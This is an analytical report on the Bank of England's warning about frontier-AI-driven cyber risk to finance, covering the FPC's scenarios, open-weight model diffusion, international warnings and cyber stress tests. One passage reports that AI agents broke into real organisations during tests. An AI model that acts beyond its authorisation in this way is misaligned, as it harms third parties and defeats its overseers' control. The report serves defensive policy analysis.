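Cost is less of a barrier to attackers than it was. The FPC noted that models had become cheaper to run as hardware and software became more efficient, and that competition could lower prices further. A criminal expecting a large ransom could already afford many attempts if each cost as much as one of AISI's simulated attacks.

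The FPC's main medium-term concern was open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. It cited AISI's evidence that these models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that their safeguards were often easy to remove. They are also cheaper to run, so the FPC thought they could become dangerous before they had fully caught up. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the target, even if better ones are available.

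Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the FPC's range is right, open-weight models should have reached a similar level between early August and early December. The evidence is mixed, because the size of the gap depends on which ability is measured. Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot planned to publish, completed "The Last Ones" only three months after Mythos Preview first did, but it was less reliable and much weaker at exploiting browser flaws.

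Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, showed how fast the gap could narrow. The company released it on 23 October after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its parameters became public on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by 3 December the model led the open-weight models on a general index of AI ability.

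None of these figures compares Kimi K3.1 Pro directly with Mythos Preview at hacking, so they neither confirm nor refute the range of four to eight months. They show that an open-weight model can be more than twice as good as its predecessor at a hacking test even when its developer has tried to limit that ability. Publishing a model's weights is also much harder to reverse than a commercial launch. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw a model in June because Anthropic controlled access to it, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

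In November, the NCSC described attacks that used cheap open models and illegally resold access. These attacks support the FPC's view that restrictions give defenders time but do not protect them indefinitely.

### How quickly firms adapt

Buying access to a good AI model doesn't make a bank safer if its staff still take weeks to install a fix. Suppose a bank takes 20 days to install a fix after a supplier publishes it. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to use the flaw, the bank finishes with 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the same process leaves the bank exposed for 15 days.

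The FPC said that the pace of repairs would depend on AI developers, software suppliers and the maintainers of open-source code, as well as on regulated firms. Breeden said at the press conference that firms use a lot of open-source code, so whoever finds a flaw in it needs a way to tell everyone affected.

### The scenarios compared

The FPC combined the three factors as follows:

| | Defenders stay ahead | Disruption spreads through shared suppliers | The backlog rises sharply |
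|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in capability | No rapid gain in attacking ability | Further gains, but no reliable autonomous attacks at scale on well-defended targets | Rapid gains, including in attacking ability |
| Attackers' access | No rapid spread | Not set out in the FPC's text | Fast, through leaks or open-weight models |
| Firms' adaptation | Fast enough | Good at large firms and suppliers, uneven elsewhere | Too slow |
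| Backlog of unfixed flaws | Broadly stable | No rapid rise at most firms | Sharp rise, including in widely used suppliers' software |
| Main channel of harm | Constant patching, faulty fixes and dependence on a few AI companies | One supplier, software component or utility disrupts several firms at once | The same flaws exploited at many firms, or untested emergency fixes |
| Severity | Manageable for the financial system | Systemic risk from correlated disruption | Materially higher risk of a system-wide event |

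Even in the best case, firms would have to keep moving money and staff into defence, which could leave less for innovation. They might also come to depend on a few AI companies to find and fix their flaws. When Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, a bank that relied on one of them for repairs would have had to manage without it for almost three weeks. Attacks on companies outside finance could still hurt banks a little, because a manufacturer that cannot ship its goods may miss a loan payment.

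The scenario with shared suppliers is milder than the worst case, and the harm comes from a different source. A large bank that has fixed nearly all its own flaws could still lose a service when a small software company fails. Even a supplier without serious damage might shut down as a precaution. The FPC also included energy and telecoms companies, because banks cannot operate for long without them.

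In the worst case, many firms would share the same known flaw. Attackers could exploit it at several firms at once, or the firms could rush to install a poorly tested fix. They would all call the supplier on the same day, and it might not have enough engineers to help them all. The disruption could then spread through payments, trading, and the clearing and settlement of trades.

### How a supplier's failure could become a financial crisis

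A technical failure threatens financial stability when it affects people and firms with no connection to the broken system.

Suppose six banks send payments through the same supplier's software. On the last Friday of the month, the supplier discovers that an intruder has used an AI agent to find and exploit an unpatched flaw in its network. It does not know what the intruder has changed, so it shuts the service down. Nobody has broken into the banks, but none of them can send wages, payments to suppliers or money for house purchases.

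The six banks were due to send other banks £3 billion during the rest of the day and to receive about the same amount. The six can still receive money but cannot send it, so the other banks could be £3 billion short by the evening. Most of them have enough in reserve, but one was counting on £200 million from the six to fund its own payments. It holds back some of those payments while it tries to borrow, and the firms waiting for the money then delay payments of their own.

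The delays can also cause losses. An investment fund that banks with one of the six has to hand over £40 million of collateral by mid-afternoon. It has the money but can't move it. The firm on the other side of the trade might agree to wait, or it might end the trade and sell the bonds it holds as security. If many firms sell at once, bond prices fall and other funds have to find more collateral.

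By evening, people are asking where their wages are. The supplier still cannot say whether the intruder altered any records, and a rumour spreads that money has been stolen. Customers of a seventh bank, which has never used the supplier, start moving their deposits because they cannot tell which banks are safe. The FPC expected confidence to suffer most when the scale of an incident was hard to judge at the time.

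The authorities could interrupt this chain at several points. The Bank of England operates the central payment system and could keep it open late so that payments go out on the intended date. It could also lend cash to sound banks against good collateral, which would cover most of the £3 billion gap. If the supplier restores its service by six o'clock with its records intact, the disruption is limited to one day and to six banks and their customers.

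However, lending does not help banks establish whether a payment file is genuine. If the intruder altered the records, the banks might have to check them before restarting, and many people would go through the weekend without their wages. The harm depends largely on how long the failure lasts and how soon someone can reliably identify what was damaged.

AI plays only a small part in this scenario. Shared suppliers failed long before frontier AI existed, and an ordinary software error could have stopped the same service. However, AI could change how often someone finds such a flaw and whether two or three suppliers fail in the same week.

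### How useful the scenarios are

The FPC called its scenarios "indicative" and gave no probabilities or loss estimates for them. By contrast, in its stress tests of bank capital, the Bank specifies a recession in numbers and calculates how much money banks would lose. Those numbers include a peak unemployment rate, which a journalist at the July press conference put at about 8%.

The difference is reasonable, because economists have data on many recessions, but no country has had a system-wide financial crisis caused by a cyberattack, let alone one that used frontier AI. A probability of 10% for the worst case would have been little more than a guess. But without any figures, a bank cannot use the scenarios to decide whether to spend £10 million or £100 million on recovery. Almost any outcome would also fit one of the three, so it is hard to show that the FPC was wrong. The committee could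 have avoided both false precision and vagueness by naming measurements to watch, such as how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones or how long firms take to install urgent fixes, and the values that would point to each scenario.

The scenarios also leave out some plausible combinations. If each of the three factors could turn out well or badly, there would be eight outcomes. The FPC did not separately describe a world in which models improve slowly but existing ones spread quickly. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November looked rather like this, because the attackers used cheap models to exploit old flaws. The factors also affect one another. A better model can help a bank repair its code faster, so rapid gains in capability do not have to coincide with slow adaptation.

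In all three scenarios, the FPC assumed much heavier patching and therefore more errors, so a bank that follows its advice and prepares for more patching will be better off whichever one occurs. But the assumption also excludes the possibility that AI finds most of the old flaws within a few years and leaves fewer to fix, which would be a better outcome than the FPC's best case.

The backlog of known, unpatched flaws is also an imperfect measure of danger. Suppose a program has 1,000 unknown flaws. An AI model finds 300 and engineers fix 100. The backlog has grown from zero to 200, but the program has 900 flaws instead of 1,000. It is safer in that sense, although the 200 known flaws become more dangerous if the list leaks. The growth in Anthropic's count of unpatched flaws is therefore a worrying sign about maintainers' capacity, but it does not prove that open-source software became less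 secure.

By December the best case looked less likely than it had in July. It required that the ability to carry out cyberattacks neither grow nor spread quickly, but GPT-6 Astra was much better at Irregular's challenges than its predecessor, and criminals were using open models. The worst case had not arrived, since the NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. The scenario with shared suppliers fits this evidence best, though the evidence is mostly about organisations other than banks.

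### The IMF, the European board and the G20 letter

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned in a post on 7 May, two months before the FPC, that financial stability risks were mounting as AI fuelled cyberattacks. The Bank of England cited this analysis to support its shared-supplier scenario, because the IMF had also emphasised the danger of many firms depending on the same technology.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole, published its report on 7 July, the same day as the FPC. It went further than the FPC on whether attackers or defenders would gain from frontier models. In a news release quoted in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), the board called the models "a paradigm shift for cybersecurity". It expected them to strengthen defences eventually, but said that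 in the short to medium term "they provide an advantage to threat actors".

PYMNTS described the two institutions' arguments as similar, but the institutions disagree about whether attackers will gain the advantage first. The FPC said the advantage could go either way, depending on its three factors. The European board said attackers would have it first and defenders might gain it later. The NCSC's David Chismon took much the same position as the board in November, and this view gives banks a clearer reason to act at once. The FPC's view is easier to defend for a well-run bank, which may stay ahead even while attackers gain against companies with weaker security.

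The board also worried that most of the leading AI companies are outside the European Union, which it said created "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks". Britain has the same problem, as the interruption to Mythos showed. The FPC treated dependence on a few AI companies mainly as a side effect of its best case and said less about which governments could cut off access.

At the end of August, Bailey took the warning to the G20, a group of major economies, in a letter to its finance ministers and central bank governors. OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026) notes that he also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries. He wrote that "cyber disruption can spread across jurisdictions through common technology providers", according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial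 stability*. This extends the shared-supplier scenario from several banks to several countries.

The letter put more weight on differences between countries. Some are much better than others at responding to and recovering from an attack, so a bank in a well-prepared country could still suffer from a failure elsewhere. Bailey urged financial institutions to prepare for much more severe scenarios than small, isolated incidents. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes him as writing that the risks "will not respect national borders". He had used almost the same words to the Treasury Committee in July, so the letter was mainly an attempt to get other governments to act on an existing judgement.

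The agreement between these institutions is weaker evidence than it seems. The FPC cited the IMF, and Bailey leads both the FPC and the Financial Stability Board. Both the FPC and the European board discussed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the early tests of those models had been misleading, several of the warnings could have been wrong for the same reason.

### How the Bank's judgement changed by November

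In July, Bailey was already describing the risks more plainly than the FPC did in its scenarios. At the press conference he called frontier AI the biggest change since December. A week later the Treasury Committee's chair asked him whether risks to financial stability had increased since January. He answered with "an unambiguous yes", citing the conflict in the Middle East and the cyber risk from frontier AI, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He also said that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly" in the Bank's decisions about where to put its staff.

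By the end of September the Bank was also concerned about AI systems acting on their own. It said security incidents during AI tests had increased the need for firms to prepare, according to Al Bayan's *«المركزي البريطاني»: قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على التصرف باستقلالية تزيد من المخاطر المالية* (2026). During the summer, agents in several tests had broken into real organisations. In its July scenarios the FPC had assumed the attackers were people using AI, so an agent that attacks a company without anyone intending it to was an additional danger.

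Regulators also became firmer in saying that AI speeds up the exploitation of flaws. In July the FPC had written that AI was "potentially" shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. By 21 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA were stating this as fact, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

In its next stability report, published on 26 November, the FPC wrote that recent developments "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously", as quoted in Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). It was referring to disrupted energy markets, worries about government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' profits. The warning is about financial weaknesses and is not a new estimate of the risk from hackers, though it sounds like the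 worst case from July.

It still matters for the cyber scenarios, because the FPC had warned in July that a cyberattack could coincide with other stresses and make them worse. In the invented case of the six banks, an investment fund with plenty of spare cash could survive a day's delay, but one that had just lost money on falling bond prices might not. If the financial system is more fragile in November than it was in July, the same technical failure can do more damage, even if attackers are no more capable.

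The FPC again treated frontier AI as a major cyber risk, alongside future quantum computers that could break today's encryption, according to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026). It also warned the financial system against relying too heavily on a single cloud provider, the danger in the scenario with shared suppliers. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter.

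## System-wide cyber stress tests

The Bank of England runs cyber stress tests, in which a group of firms work through the same invented disruption and explain how they would respond. The Bank completed tests in 2022 and 2024, and neither scenario involved AI. A third test, about the failure of a cloud company and other suppliers, has been under way since April 2026. The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test.

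### How cyber tests differ from capital tests

The Bank's best-known stress tests examine whether each bank would have enough capital left after taking losses. In 2025 it tested how the seven largest banks and building societies would fare in deep recessions at home and abroad, with falling asset prices and higher interest rates, according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*. The Bank publishes the results for each bank by name, as it did in an annex to its *Financial Stability Report December 2025* (2025).

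*Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025), a letter from two of the Bank's executive directors to financial firms, points out that capital absorbs losses but "does not mitigate the impacts of operational disruption". A bank with billions in capital still cannot pay wages while its payment software is down. In a cyber test, the Bank therefore wants to know which payments staff could send by other means, which customers would run short of cash, and when other firms would lose confidence. Participants supply data and discuss their answers in workshops.

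Firms choose whether to take part, and nobody passes or fails. The FPC's original plan, from 2018, was stricter. According to a summary by Finadium, a financial research company, firms would have to show that they could restore vital services in time, and agree remedial plans if they could not. The FPC planned to rely on the judgement of experts such as the NCSC because there were no past cyber crises on which to base a scenario.

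After a voluntary pilot in 2019, the FPC decided to make the 2022 test exploratory. It explained in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021) that cyber stress testing was still relatively new. Participants would have to share their findings and plans with their supervisors, so the Bank could still press an ill-prepared firm to improve. The tests remain exploratory in 2026, and the Bank publishes general findings but not individual firms' results.

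### The FPC's deadline for payments

The tests use the FPC's impact tolerance for payments as a common standard. In March 2021 the Committee decided that, after a cyberattack, the financial system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the "value date", the day they are due. It chose that limit because longer disruption could begin to cause material harm to the economy. International standards are stricter for operators of financial market infrastructures, the shared systems that firms use to move money and securities. Those operators should be able to resume critical work safely within two hours and finish settlement the same day.

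The FPC recognised from the start that a bank might do more harm by rushing to meet the deadline than by missing it, especially if an attacker had corrupted its data. It explored this problem in the 2022 test and then revised the tolerance in the Bank of England's *FPC summary and record March 2023* (2023). It kept the deadline but also acknowledged that a bank sometimes cannot restore its service until another organisation, such as a payment system operator, has recovered. The FPC expects firms to have other measures ready for both situations.

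The 2023 revision also extended the tolerance from cyber incidents to all operational disruptions, including faulty patches, so it is relevant to both parts of the July 2026 warning.

The exceptions make the deadline more realistic but harder to enforce. When a bank misses it, supervisors have to decide whether recovery was impossible or dangerous, and whether the bank could have avoided the problem by preparing better. The Bank of England now describes the tolerance as covering settlement, the final exchange of securities and money after a trade, as well as payments. In the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the FPC said it would consider setting expectations for how quickly firms should restore other services.

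### The 2022 test: corrupted payment data

The first full test came later than the Bank had intended. In May 2020 the FPC changed its plans because the Bank and the firms were busy with the pandemic. It kept this out of the published record for ten months because it feared that announcing the change might increase the risk of attacks.

The Bank invited large firms and some smaller ones that provided or used a UK retail payment scheme, the kind that carries wages and household bills. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes the scenario, in which an attacker with help from an insider changed payee details at two firms at the same time to redirect payments. Staff discovered and confirmed the attack outside business hours.

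The test was a desktop exercise and did not involve live payment systems. The Bank told participants to assume that the attack had succeeded, and did not examine the controls meant to prevent or detect it. Each firm adapted the scenario to its own systems, then had to document how it would meet the FPC's deadline. A firm that could not meet the deadline had to document the harm that might follow, the obstacles it faced and how far its plan depended on other firms.

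Corrupted data creates a harder choice than a simple outage. Suppose a bank has a million payments due today, averaging £500, and an attacker has changed the payee on 10,000 of them, but the bank does not know which. It can send everything on time and pay £5 million to criminals, or hold everything back and make 990,000 unaltered payments late.

With a reliable copy of the original payee details, the bank could compare the two sets of records, release the 990,000 payments that match and hold the rest. Comparing a million records by hand would take far too long, so Breeden and Mackinnon told firms to develop and test automated tools before an incident. They expected payment system operators to be an important source of clean data and told them to prepare for that role.

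A bank may also be able to send payments through a different system. The letter urged firms to test whether they could do this safely, quickly and at scale, and to consider how much capacity the alternative has. A backup that works when one bank tests it alone might not work when several banks need it at once.

If payments are going to be late, firms can still reduce the harm by handing out emergency cash or extending overdrafts, so that a customer whose wages have not arrived can buy food. The FPC concluded that such measures could limit the economic damage even when firms missed the deadline. Breeden and Mackinnon wanted the industry to agree on common arrangements, because customers would be confused if one bank offered help and another did not.

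The remaining findings concerned coordination. A bank that reroutes payments or cuts a connection can cause trouble for others, so firms need to know in advance how their counterparts are likely to act. The letter encouraged firms to agree who may take urgent decisions at night or at weekends, and to prepare messages they could adapt for customers and the press.

### The 2024 test: a suspected attack on settlement

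The Bank's next test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another and to large clients, rather than household payments. The scenario was a cyberattack that might have corrupted the records used to settle transactions. Participants considered three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. They included universal and specialist banks, while representatives of the insurance and building society sectors modelled how the disruption would affect the services' customers.

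Other firms behave differently depending on the version. While an attack is only suspected, a bank's counterparties may wait for more information. Once it is confirmed, they are more likely to cut their connections to the bank, which makes recovery slower and more complicated. In a longer disruption, unsettled trades accumulate and customers wait longer for money they were counting on. Some may sell assets cheaply to raise cash. Eventually firms may stop trading because they doubt new trades will settle. In its letter, the Bank identifies this as the point where a technical failure becomes a failure of the market.

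Mackinnon and Benjamin found that participants were good at modelling scenarios and had mature plans for response and recovery. However, most did not have a mature understanding of the FPC's impact tolerance, or of how a disruption at their own firm could create wider financial instability. Many of the people planning for a crisis apparently still thought mainly about their own firm's recovery, several years after the FPC set the tolerance in 2021.

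Some participants said they would process no transactions during the disruption. One reason was that every payment made by hand must be reconciled later, which could delay the return to normal service. The other was that some firms thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting some customers ahead of others.

The FCA said a firm is unlikely to break the rules by putting the payments most important to financial stability first, and is more likely to break them by "rigidly processing payments in the order they were submitted" without considering the wider effects.

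The order in which a bank processes payments by hand matters. Suppose a bank normally settles 5,000 transactions a day and its staff can handle 200 by hand. If they take the first 200 in the queue, they might spend the day on routine transfers while the 4,000th is a £300 million payment that another bank needs to fund its own payments that afternoon. To find that payment, the bank needs data on what each payment is for and who depends on it. Mackinnon and Benjamin advised firms to consider whether they had such data. They also found that some participants had not tested every workaround available to them.

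Lending can help customers whose money is stuck. Participants that provided settlement services could offer credit in the scenarios, but only up to a limit. They also knew too little about their customers' finances to be sure they could meet demand for credit in a longer disruption.

Communication had a similar weakness. Participants understood the Sector Response Framework, which firms use to coordinate in a crisis, but noted that client-facing staff might not know it or their own firm's emergency procedures. Those staff would be among the first to hear from worried customers, and a wrong answer could start a rumour.

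### Deciding whether to disconnect

The hardest decision in the 2024 test was whether to disconnect from a system that might be compromised. Suppose a bank settles trades through a shared infrastructure, and its security team sees signs that someone may have broken into it. If the bank disconnects, it protects itself and other firms to which it might pass on the attack. But it can no longer settle trades through the infrastructure or use any workaround that relies on the same connection.

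Whether a bank should disconnect depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that disconnecting for a day costs the bank £5 million in compensation and lost fees, whether or not there is an attack, and that staying connected during a real attack costs it £100 million in damage. If the bank counts only its own losses, it should disconnect when it thinks the chance of a real attack is above 5%, because 5% of £100 million is £5 million.

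Now suppose that the missing payments would also cost other firms £45 million, while an attack that spread through the bank would cost them £150 million:

| Invented example: what the bank takes into account | Cost of disconnecting | Cost of staying connected if the attack is real | Disconnect if the chance of a real attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | £5m | £100m | 5% |
| Also the harm to others from missing payments | £50m | £100m | 50% |
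| Also the harm to others if the attack spreads | £50m | £250m | 20% |
| All of these, with an emergency link for urgent payments | £15m | £250m | 6% |

In this example, a bank disconnects too readily if it considers only itself, and waits too long if it considers customers' payments but forgets that the attack could spread. The figures could easily be different, but the bank needs to consider both kinds of harm to others, which many participants in the 2024 test were not used to doing.

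The last row reflects one of Mackinnon and Benjamin's main suggestions, that firms explore whether they could keep a reduced connection. A bank might block incoming data but still send its most urgent payments by hand. If a safe link like this avoided £35 million of the harm from disconnecting, the bank could justify cutting its main connection on much weaker evidence. The link would be especially valuable against a fast-moving AI agent, because the bank would have less time to find out whether the attack was real.

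The bank also has to consider how it would reconnect, because other firms will want an independent specialist to confirm that its systems are clean. Participants acknowledged that this could take longer than their own impact tolerances and the FPC's allow. If the specialist needs three days, a bank that disconnects completely at ten in the morning will miss that day's deadline unless it has another way to make its critical payments.

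Someone who understands both the technology and the business therefore needs to be involved. A security manager may see disconnection as the safe choice, while the manager responsible for settlement knows which clients would run out of money by the afternoon. Mackinnon and Benjamin wanted these teams to discuss their plans with each other and with customers before an incident. CMORG was working on best practice for reconnection when the two wrote in July 2025.

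An attack on several firms would make all this harder. If ten banks disconnected on the same morning, they could all be waiting for the same few specialists to certify them. Each bank's plan might look sensible on its own, but the specialists could not carry out all ten.

### CORST26 and the SIMEX26 simulation

In July 2025 the FPC approved new objectives for the tests, which the Bank renamed Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Tests, or CORSTs. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the tests should reveal weaknesses across the sector and their possible effects on financial stability. They should also assess whether firms can respond and recover, separately and together. Another aim, which follows from what the Bank learned in 2024, is to help firms understand their role in managing risks to the whole system.

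The new name reflects a wider scope. Future tests will go beyond payments and settlement, and can cover disruption not caused by hackers. The Bank will invite all systemically important firms to take part in rotation, and participation will remain voluntary. It will also ask organisations it does not regulate to join as observers and advisers. A cloud company, for example, could then correct a bank's assumption about how quickly the company would restore a service.

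The Bank launched the CORST26 stress test in April 2026. Participants are exploring what would happen if a cloud service provider and other outside suppliers were disrupted. The test runs throughout 2026, and the Bank plans to publish general findings in summer 2027.

CORST26 launched in the same month that Claude Mythos Preview was announced, but it is not an AI test. The Bank chose the scenario before the FPC issued its July warning, and the scenario's description does not mention AI. The test is still highly relevant to the warning because the FPC's scenario of disruption through shared suppliers begins with the same kind of failure. A bank that loses its cloud provider has to find another way to make payments, whatever caused the loss.

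The cause matters more when the bank tries to recover. After an ordinary outage, its data will often be intact and it can restart when the provider does, but after an attack it must check whether anyone has altered its data or backups, and the attacker may try again. If CORST26 deals mainly with lost access, its findings will show how well banks can work without a supplier, but much less about how quickly they could trust it again.

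The Bank aligned CORST26 with SIMEX26, the industry's 2026 simulation exercise. Business Quarter reported that CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption to a global cloud provider in October 2026. The report does not use the name SIMEX26, but the year and subject match.

Simulations and stress tests produce different evidence because people in a simulation have to make decisions as events unfold, with incomplete information, while those in a stress test have months to collect data and work out the consequences. Using similar scenarios should let the Bank compare the two. For example, if a bank's written plan for CORST26 depends on switching suppliers within four hours, but its managers spent four hours in the simulation deciding whether to switch, the plan needs to change.

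### How AI entered the tests

Before Mythos appeared, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for AI stress tests in its report on AI in financial services and accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden, the deputy governor, rejected the criticism in her letter of 1 April 2026 and said the Bank was already examining the risks through scenario analysis and simulations, according to an April story in Insurance Journal.

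As part of this work, the Bank was studying whether AI trading agents might show "herding", in which many of them react to an event in the same way. If they all sell at once, prices fall further than they otherwise would. This could happen without a hacker or a software flaw. The AI scenarios that Breeden promised for the Bank's cyber tests did not yet have a date.

After Mythos, the Bank became more specific about what the tests should cover. In his July letter to the Treasury Committee, Bailey wrote that the tests would probably have to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to related failures across technology suppliers. The Bank would also consider whether its existing expectations, tools and coordination arrangements would be enough if AI left less time to identify, contain and recover from an attack.

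Correlation between suppliers' failures can turn a remote possibility into one that a bank has to plan for. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are unrelated, both suppliers will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years. Now suppose that half of each supplier's failures come from a flaw in a component that both use, which attackers exploit at both companies at the same time. Each supplier is as reliable as before, but both will fail in the same year about once a century. A bank that keeps the second supplier as a backup for the first will greatly overestimate its safety if it assumes the failures are unrelated.

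UK Finance noted in July that the FPC's concern about shared suppliers extended to AI companies. A test designed for AI could include the loss of a model that banks use for repairs, as well as failures of cloud, telecoms and energy companies.

The Bank's 2027 CORST will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter, which attributes the plan to the stability report of 26 November. Participants will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, how firms and the wider sector would respond, and how they would restore services. That description could cover an attack by criminals who use AI, a failure of AI systems that banks rely on, or both.

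The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026, in which financial authorities would mainly practise coordinating their responses to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents, rather than test banks' own recovery. If three banks and a payment system need help in the same hour, officials have to decide who speaks to the public, which firm gets technical support first, and whether to keep the central payment system open late. An exercise can expose disagreement about these decisions within a day. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities.

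The Bank may run a separate test of AI's effects on markets. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reports that AI was one option for the next system-wide exploratory scenario. In these exercises, the Bank studies how banks, funds and other investors affect one another in a crisis. The current one is about private markets, and its hypothetical recession already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Bank had not decided on the next one. Even if it chooses AI, the exercise might cover trading agents or share prices rather than cyberattacks.

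### Whether the timetable is fast enough

The Bank's tests take a long time compared with the pace of AI:

| Test | Main subject | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Corrupted data in retail payments | March 2023 |
| 2024 | Possible corruption of wholesale settlement data | July 2025 |
| 2026 | Failure of a cloud provider and other suppliers | Due in summer 2027 |
| 2027 | Frontier AI | No date reported |

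The FPC agreed the outline of the 2022 test in March 2021, and the findings were published two years later. CORST26 will take about 15 months from launch to findings. If the 2027 test starts in spring and takes as long, the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2028, two years after the FPC's warning.

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) described the timescale of the threat from frontier AI in months. The estimates of how fast AI models are improving at hacking also suggest rapid change. If the length of task the models can complete keeps doubling every four to six months, it will grow between 16- and 64-fold in two years. The trend may not last that long, but the Bank would be unwise to count on it stopping. An attack scenario written in early 2027 could be out of date before the stress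 test's findings are published.

The Bank has sped up its testing somewhat. Its earlier tests were two years apart, but the AI test comes only a year after CORST26. It will begin before the CORST26 findings are published unless the Bank starts it late in 2027. The December exercise comes sooner still, and should give the authorities some lessons within eight months of the Mythos announcement.

Participants also learn sooner than the publication date suggests, because the workshops take place while the test is running. Some had already begun to change their plans by the time the Bank published its 2024 findings. Other firms had to wait longer. The Bank relaxed the confidentiality rules only in July 2025, when it encouraged participants to share their experience with customers and industry groups. Because the threat develops so quickly, the Bank could send every firm a short summary soon after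 the workshops and leave the full analysis for later.

Many of the lessons will also still apply as AI models change. Whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, a bank will need clean copies of its data, a list of its most urgent payments and a tested way to reconnect. The Bank of England assumes that an attack has succeeded, so it can test banks without predicting exactly which methods attackers will use in 2028, but it still needs a roughly accurate estimate of the speed and scale of the disruption, and AI could change both.

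There is a good case for keeping the tests exploratory. If firms could fail, they would have a reason to volunteer only when they expected to do well, and to hide doubts about their plans. Participants explained honestly why they would stop all transactions, which revealed the misunderstanding about the FCA's rules and let the FCA correct it for the whole industry. A pass mark would also be hard to set. With so little experience of system-wide cyberattacks, the Bank might choose a scenario that was too easy and give banks false confidence.

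The weakness of this approach is that firms may be slow to act on what they learn. After the 2022 test, Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to identify and prioritise critical payments. In the 2024 test, some participants still planned to process nothing, and some had not tested all their workarounds. The two tests covered different markets and probably different firms, so the comparison is imperfect. But the repetition is still a bad sign, because the Bank had also sent the 2022 findings to non-participants and told them to use the lessons.

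The Bank could separate exploration from enforcement by keeping the workshops free of pass marks, then having supervisors check a year later whether each firm had made specific improvements. For example, a supervisor could ask a bank to show that it can identify its 200 most urgent payments within an hour, or restore clean payment records by the end of the day. This would revive part of the FPC's 2018 plan, under which firms had to demonstrate that they could meet the standard, without requiring the Bank to grade answers to a hypothetical crisis.

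Banks can also start before 2027. Alongside the 2024 findings, Mackinnon and Benjamin listed changes that make a scenario more severe, and noted that a firm can try variations without repeating the whole test. In an afternoon, a bank's managers could work through a version of the 2024 scenario in which the attack reaches two suppliers, the first backup is unavailable, and staff have one hour to decide instead of six.

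## What banks and authorities were asked to do

The UK authorities responded to frontier AI mainly with advice on how to meet rules that already applied. The joint statement that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued on 15 May 2026 covered five areas, and the FPC endorsed its practical steps in July. Regulators have since drafted more general guidance on cyber resilience, published separate advice on AI and begun to oversee some large suppliers directly. They have not decided whether to require banks to build stronger ways of recovering from an attack.

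### The five areas of the joint statement

The authorities first wanted boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI well enough to set a direction and oversee the staff who manage the risk. They said spending should reflect the threat, including the extra danger from systems that suppliers no longer support. To decide what to spend, a board would need a list of the bank's unsupported systems, the important services that depend on each one, and the cost of replacing it. The FCA and its partners also told firms to consider whether they had suitable insurance.

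The authorities said firms should be able to assess and fix software flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, while controlling the risk that the fixes cause problems. The NCSC helped CMORG, the joint body of firms and authorities, develop its June guidance. That guidance indicated that the time to fix a flaw may have to fall from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026).

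Many banks would have to reorganise their work to achieve that. If a bank allows changes to its payment system on only one night a fortnight, it waits a week on average to install a finished fix. Nightly slots would cut the average wait to half a day, but the bank would need staff and automated tests ready every night. The advice responds to both the surge in reported flaws and the risk that hurried fixes cause outages. The authorities left each bank to decide what to do when the two risks conflict.

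The authorities wanted firms to be able to identify and monitor the outside software and services in their networks, including open-source code. To do this, a bank would need an up-to-date inventory that covers the components inside its suppliers' products. During October's emergency, staff with such an inventory could have quickly listed every product that contained PHP, instead of asking each supplier and waiting for a reply. According to Financial Planning Today, more than 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. In his July letter to the Treasury Committee, Bailey added that firms should plan for an attacker compromising a supplier's infrastructure and make sure they can still restore the service.

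The authorities told firms to control access, secure their networks and protect their data so that an AI model has fewer ways to get in. These measures address the kind of weaknesses that CBEST testers exploited, such as weak passwords and poorly separated networks. For example, a bank might remove thousands of unnecessary permissions and put its payment system on a separate part of the network.

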